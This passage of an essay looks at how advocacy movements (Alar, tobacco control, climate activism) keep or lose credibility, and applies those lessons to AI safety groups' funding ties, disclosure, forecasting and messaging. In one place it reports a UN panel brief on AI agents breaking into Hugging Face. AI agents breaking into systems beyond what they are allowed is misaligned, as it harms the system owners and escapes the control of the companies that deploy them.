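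The group's defenders reply that the EPA also considered Alar's breakdown product a probable human carcinogen and, weeks before the broadcast, had announced that it would move to ban Alar. Even the agency's estimate was 45 times the one-in-a-million risk that regulators often treat as negligible. When Washington State growers sued CBS, an appeals court ruled against them in 1995 because they had not shown that the broadcast was false, but it did not find that the broadcast was true.

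Alar was therefore worth regulating, but the published risk was probably several times too high, and people didn't need to throw out their apple juice. Each side remembers only the part that supports its view. The obvious advice for advocates is to print the regulator's estimate beside their own and explain the difference. This would have made the report more honest, but it's unclear whether *60 Minutes* would have covered a risk of 45 in a million.

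### The quarrel inside tobacco control

Exaggeration is harder to correct when the person objecting is on the same side. Michael Siegel, a public health researcher at Boston University and a longtime supporter of smoking bans, complained in 2007 that anti-smoking groups were overstating what brief exposure to secondhand smoke does to the heart. Some told the public that half an hour of exposure could put a healthy non-smoker at risk of a heart attack. The research they relied on had found temporary changes in how blood vessels work, which are concerning but far from a heart attack. Phillips, whose commentary appeared alongside Siegel's article, says other activists "excommunicated" Siegel for the criticism.

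Phillips also ridicules claims that smoke in public places causes 10, 40 or even 60 percent of all heart attacks. He names a 2004 study of Helena, Montana, by Stanton Glantz and two colleagues. During the six months when the city enforced a smoking ban, its hospital admitted 24 people with heart attacks, 40 percent fewer than the average of 40 in the same months of other years. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall ran from 0.3 to 31.7 admissions, so the true effect could have been almost nothing. Anyone who quoted the 40 percent without the interval was using a figure that was likely to be revised down. Later studies of much larger populations mostly found smaller falls, and some found none.

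The smokeless tobacco industry paid for part of Phillips's research, which gave him an interest in the dispute. He discloses the funding and says the company had no control over the work. His claim that researchers could show disease only at the highest exposures also goes further than the Surgeon General's review supports. Siegel is the better witness because, by Phillips's account, he took no industry money and activists attacked him anyway.

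That detail matters because Phillips thinks his opponents used funding as a pretext for attacking results they disliked. The way Siegel was treated supports Phillips in one case, but it can't show that concern about tobacco money was usually insincere. A movement that punishes members for pointing out errors keeps those errors until an opponent finds them. This is a judgement based on who has a reason to look for them.

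### Keeping the industry out

Tobacco control has the strictest rule on independence. According to *The FCTC Turns 10* (Wipfli, 2016), the World Health Organization barred the industry from the negotiations on its tobacco treaty, even as an observer, though companies could speak at a public hearing beforehand. The rule came about after American lawsuits opened the industry's files in 1998 and the organisation had them searched for plans directed at itself. The search found that companies had paid consultants to "attack WHO" and "discredit key individuals".

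Article 5.3 of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests". Guidelines governments adopted in 2008 advise officials to meet tobacco companies only when necessary to regulate them, to do so openly, and to refuse partnerships and gifts. Many health charities and some journals follow the same principle. In 2013, the BMJ stopped publishing research funded by tobacco companies.

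Nobody has isolated the effect of Article 5.3, because countries that enforce it strictly also tend to have strong tobacco laws and active campaigners. Wipfli credits the treaty as a whole with progress but warns that "policies on paper" do not keep companies away. The case for the rule rests on the tobacco industry's record and on studies like Barnes and Bero's, which found that researchers' conclusions correlated with their industry ties.

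Refusing one source of money makes a movement depend more on the others. By 2016 Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, had committed over $650 million to tobacco control worldwide, and Wipfli says governments can't rely on this indefinitely. Phillips complains that no major research programme on safer tobacco products could find substantial funding outside the industry. If he is right, the boycott left useful questions to industry-funded researchers, whose answers others trusted least.

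A full version of Article 5.3 would suit AI badly. Tobacco control aims to shrink an industry whose main product kills people who use it as intended, whereas most advocates of AI safety want regulators to understand the companies' models, which requires talking to the companies. Parts of the rule would be easier to apply to AI. Officials could publish records of their meetings with AI companies, and groups that rate those companies could refuse funding from them.

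### What happens when people disclose a conflict

Disclosing a conflict of interest is the easiest safeguard, but it can make advice more biased. In a 2005 study, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked volunteers to guess the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate and others if it was high. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high guesses suggested about $20 when the guesser didn't know about the conflict and about $24 when the guesser knew.

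The guessers discounted the biased advice, but not by enough, so disclosure made their guesses worse. The advisers may have exaggerated to offset the discount they expected, or felt free to mislead someone who had been warned. A campaigner with a reputation to protect might behave better than a stranger giving advice about coins.

Disclosure can also reduce trust in good work. In a 2012 experiment by Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues, 269 American doctors read summaries of invented drug trials. The odds that they would prescribe a drug were about half as high when the summary listed a company as the trial's funder as when it listed a government institute. Company funding lowered the doctors' trust in rigorous trials about as much as in weak ones.

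An advocate who discloses a tie should therefore expect to lose some trust, perhaps more than the tie deserves. The main reason to disclose anyway is that readers are entitled to know. Although these experiments did not test it, a tie also looks like a secret when an opponent uncovers it, as happened to Kevin Folta when a records request revealed Monsanto's grant to his university.

### Scientists who take sides

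Many scientists fear that campaigning will damage their credibility. In the best-known test, John Kotcher and colleagues (2017) showed each of 1,235 Americans one of six statements by a fictional climate scientist, ranging from a research finding to a call for a particular policy. People found him about equally credible in five of the six, including when he urged limits on carbon dioxide from coal plants. His credibility fell only when he called for more nuclear power stations. It seems to have depended more on which policy he advocated than on whether he advocated one.

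Newer experiments have tested protest, which is riskier. In *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism*, Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026) showed each participant two profiles, one of an activist scientist and one of a non-activist scientist. They measured the gap between the two in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

| | First study (491 people) | Second study (636 people) |
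|---|---|---|
| What the activist did | Attended rallies and wrote to politicians | Organised street protests; police arrested the scientist for blocking trains |
| What the other scientist did | Spoke to the media and gave public lectures | Taught, organised lectures and answered questions |
| Loss of perceived competence or expertise | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| Effect on the message | No significant change in agreement | Findings 0.54 less credible |
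| Trust in the scientist's field | Not measured | 0.25 lower |

The second study probably overstates how much an arrest damages a scientist's credibility. Its comparison profile praised the scientist for openly answering questions with "evidence-based information", so participants were comparing an arrested activist with a model teacher. They also saw both profiles together, which would have sharpened the contrast. Even so, they rated the activist's expertise at 5.42 out of 7, well above the midpoint.

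Thürmer and colleagues adapted the arrest story from a 2024 experiment on college students. After reading it, the students became more worried about climate change and thought no less of the scientist, but they leaned left and mostly supported environmental action. In *Out of the labs and into the streets*, Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025) tested 2,856 Americans and found no sign that a scientist who joined a protest seemed less credible than one who only endorsed it. They did not include a scientist who stayed out of politics, so they could not tell whether both had lost some credibility.

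Ordinary advocacy therefore seems to do little harm to a scientist's credibility, and getting arrested does more, except perhaps among people who already agree. This evidence is about climate scientists, whom Americans already see in party terms, so the harm to AI researchers may be larger or smaller. Thürmer and colleagues summarise an experiment that is less encouraging for AI safety advocates, most of whom recommend regulation. Writing opinion articles raised a climate scientist's credibility, but the gain disappeared when the articles recommended regulation.

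A scientist's audience includes other scientists as well as the public. *Advocacy*, a 2025 paper based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, points out that a scientist who campaigns can lose the confidence of colleagues, who are the people able to judge the work.

### Radical groups and their moderate allies

What others in a movement do can hurt or help a group that behaves well. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments with 2,772 people. Participants read about one campaign group, which had either moderate or radical tactics and aims, and then about a second, moderate group that was described the same way to everyone.

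When one group used radical tactics, such as dousing delivery trucks with animal blood, people supported a second group slightly more. Average support for the second group rose from 5.01 to 5.25 in an experiment on animal rights and from 69.3 to 73.2, on a longer scale, in one on climate. Both gains are about 0.14 standard deviations. In the animal rights experiment, most of the gain came when the group using radical tactics had moderate aims. The radicals themselves lost a lot of support, and their aims reduced it about twice as much as their tactics did.

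Simpson and colleagues warn that their design may favour this result, because people read about the two groups one after the other. The effect looks less dependable outside the laboratory. In *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments. When coverage of the road-blocking group Last Generation increased, articles became more favourable to the moderate Fridays for Future over the following month. Comments also became more favourable at left-leaning outlets, but they became more hostile at right-leaning ones. The gains disappeared over longer periods.

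In *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*, Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) examined the British group whose members threw soup at a Van Gogh. The group did not turn the public against climate policy, though critics had predicted it would, but it had little control over how newspapers described it. The Daily Mail needed no public relations firm to label the group "eco-zealots", a term it used in 792 of the 2,506 articles that mentioned the group.

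A moderate AI group might therefore gain a little if Stop AI blocks another doorway. Counting on that would be reckless, because opponents can tie the moderates to the radicals, as Chris Lehane did after the firebombing of Sam Altman's home. Moderates can reply by condemning violence, but if they also disown peaceful activists who demand more than they do, they help any company that wants to divide the movement.

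### Warning people about misleading techniques

Advocates can also try to protect the public from bad arguments in advance. John Cook, Stephan Lewandowsky and Ullrich Ecker (2017) tested this on climate change. In their second experiment, 392 Americans read about a petition that claimed tens of thousands of scientists rejected the danger. Some had first read an explanation of how campaigns use fake experts, illustrated with an old cigarette advertisement that cited doctors. The petition increased the divide between people who strongly favoured free markets and those who didn't, but only among participants who hadn't read the explanation.

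In a much larger study in 2023, Tobia Spampatti and colleagues gave 6,816 people in 12 countries one of six protective messages before exposing them to climate disinformation. The disinformation reduced belief in climate change by 0.16 standard deviations, and the messages provided almost no protection. The study did not directly replicate the earlier one, because its messages covered topics such as the scientific consensus and trust in scientists instead of explaining a misleading technique.

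Warning people about how tobacco companies used experts may also lead them to dismiss any expert an AI company quotes, including one who is right. A 2023 reanalysis of games that teach people to spot misinformation found that players mostly became more suspicious of everything, including true news. A fair test of the warning would include both honest and fake experts and check whether it helps people tell them apart.

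### Independence and disclosure in AI safety

Donors to AI safety groups, such as Moskovitz and Tallinn, invested early in Anthropic, which gives the groups a conflict of interest that tobacco control mostly avoided. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, a post on an effective altruism forum, names Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency founder later convicted of fraud, as another early investor who was among the movement's largest funders.

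Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) argues from the left that money meant for distant strangers increasingly goes to other effective altruists. Funding people one agrees with is normal, and someone who wants research on AI deception has few other people to fund. But when donors, researchers and reviewers all know each other, outsiders have more reason to ask whether anyone would notice a mistake.

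Staff who change jobs can take these conflicts with them. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, an employee of the largest donor disclosed that his new job would give him shares in the company. He planned to arrange his finances so that he could afford to quit or to have the shares lose their value. A reader asked why he would accept shares at all, when his work might lead him to conclude that a model was unsafe to release. The reader had the better argument, because refusing the shares would have removed much of the conflict, while disclosure only told people about it.

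The United Nations faced the same problem in September 2026. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI announced a brief by 40 "independent experts" on how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Four days later, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The UN acknowledged conflicts of interest.

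This brief said the incident involved neglect of basic cybersecurity and raised serious questions about how companies train AI agents, so an investor in OpenAI is unlikely to have asked for it. Still, a panel that calls itself independent should disclose its ties to such an investor before a journalist reports them.

The UN's scientific panel on AI had been slow to set out its rules. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, its founding resolution left its procedures open, whereas the UN's climate panel has rules on conflicts of interest. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* notes that the panel named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not how much they gave. It adds that naming donors does not by itself manage their influence.

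Individual members can have overlapping roles too. In *One Expert, Many Seats*, a personal newsletter, Kahl (2026) describes the British appointments of the panel's co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Bengio chaired a government-commissioned report on AI safety, and the institute he founded received a £720,000 contract without competition, partly because of that role. He also joined the advisory board of a programme that funds a project he leads. Kahl objects that nobody has been shown to check how the roles fit together, though he does not allege wrongdoing. A published list of the decisions Bengio stayed out of would answer that objection.

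Other critics disagree with the panel's reasoning. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) argues that the brief treats a company's negligence as a puzzle about machines, and that ordinary legal liability would be enough reason to act. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) had similarly argued that the panel's earlier report defines AI in a way that leaves out the people who build it. The brief does attribute agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices", so the disagreement is partly about emphasis. Readers can settle it by reading the brief, without knowing who funds the panel or its critics.

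Some defenders of the AI safety movement think its opponents pick targets by asking what will help them win, so that cleaner finances would not spare it. They may be right about the opponents. The stronger reasons for reform have to do with the groups' own reliability:

- Groups that rate AI companies could refuse money from those companies and from their large shareholders.
- Donors could sell their shares, or leave grants on AI policy to people with no stake.
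- Groups could publish the share of their income that comes from each large donor.
- Advisers could withdraw from decisions that affect their own funders, and say so publicly.

These proposals rest on judgement, since nobody has tested them on AI safety groups. The first two would be expensive. A small group that turned down its only large donor might have to close, so it would first need new donors with no stake in AI.

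### Forecasts that can fail

An advocate can earn trust by making predictions that other people can check. Vague predictions don't help. For example, if someone says AI "could" kill everyone by 2030 and it doesn't, they haven't been proved wrong.

Putting a number on the danger only partly solves the problem. If one person thinks the risk of catastrophe is 2 percent a year and another thinks it is zero, the first still sees about a 90 percent chance (0.98⁵) of five safe years. Five years without a catastrophe would therefore provide little evidence about who is right.

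Advocates can instead forecast earlier events, such as when AI will complete a certain kind of task without help or how many serious incidents companies will report in a year. A common way to score such forecasts is to square the gap between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If an event never happened, someone who gave it a 90 percent chance scores 0.81, and someone who gave it 20 percent scores 0.04. One good score may be luck, so it takes many forecasts, perhaps fifty, to learn much about a person's judgement.

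*AI 2027*, a scenario that the non-profit AI Futures Project published in April 2025, set out developments month by month, and its authors have since publicly revised their expected dates. This is braver than giving a general warning, because opponents can quote every missed date. In forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence agencies, practice and short training improved accuracy, mostly on questions about the coming year. The idea that making dated forecasts also wins trust is a guess. The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. That did not happen, and although he remained famous, critics of environmentalism still quote him.

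### Whether to lead with extinction

AI safety advocates disagree about which danger to mention first. In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a non-profit that studies protest movements, ran a randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. On its index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored highest, at 100, and human extinction lowest, at 14. The scores are relative, so 14 does not mean that 14 percent of people would act. Some advocates conclude that campaigns should begin with harms people can see, such as those from data centres and children's chatbots, and that regulators can extend the resulting rules later.

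Some evidence also supports leading with the risk of extinction. The British group ControlAI used warnings about extinction to persuade more than a hundred members of Parliament to support AI safety measures. Legislators who have time for a briefing may respond differently from people reading a page in a survey. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments also suggest that reading about extinction doesn't make people care less about present harms.

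Some critics would drop the subject of superintelligence for reasons unrelated to persuasion. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, an AlgorithmWatch position paper, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously but think talk of superintelligence weakens the analysis governments need. They would rather focus on who is accountable for the systems companies build. An advocate who thinks superintelligence is likely within a few years can't accept that advice without hiding her main concern.

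The trial measured whether a message persuades people, not whether it is true. If an advocate thinks extinction is the main danger but talks only about water bills because they poll better, her audience can't judge her real reasons, and a journalist who discovers them can report that she hid them. She can avoid this by stating both concerns openly and by campaigning on a present harm only if she would still want the rule if there were no risk of extinction.
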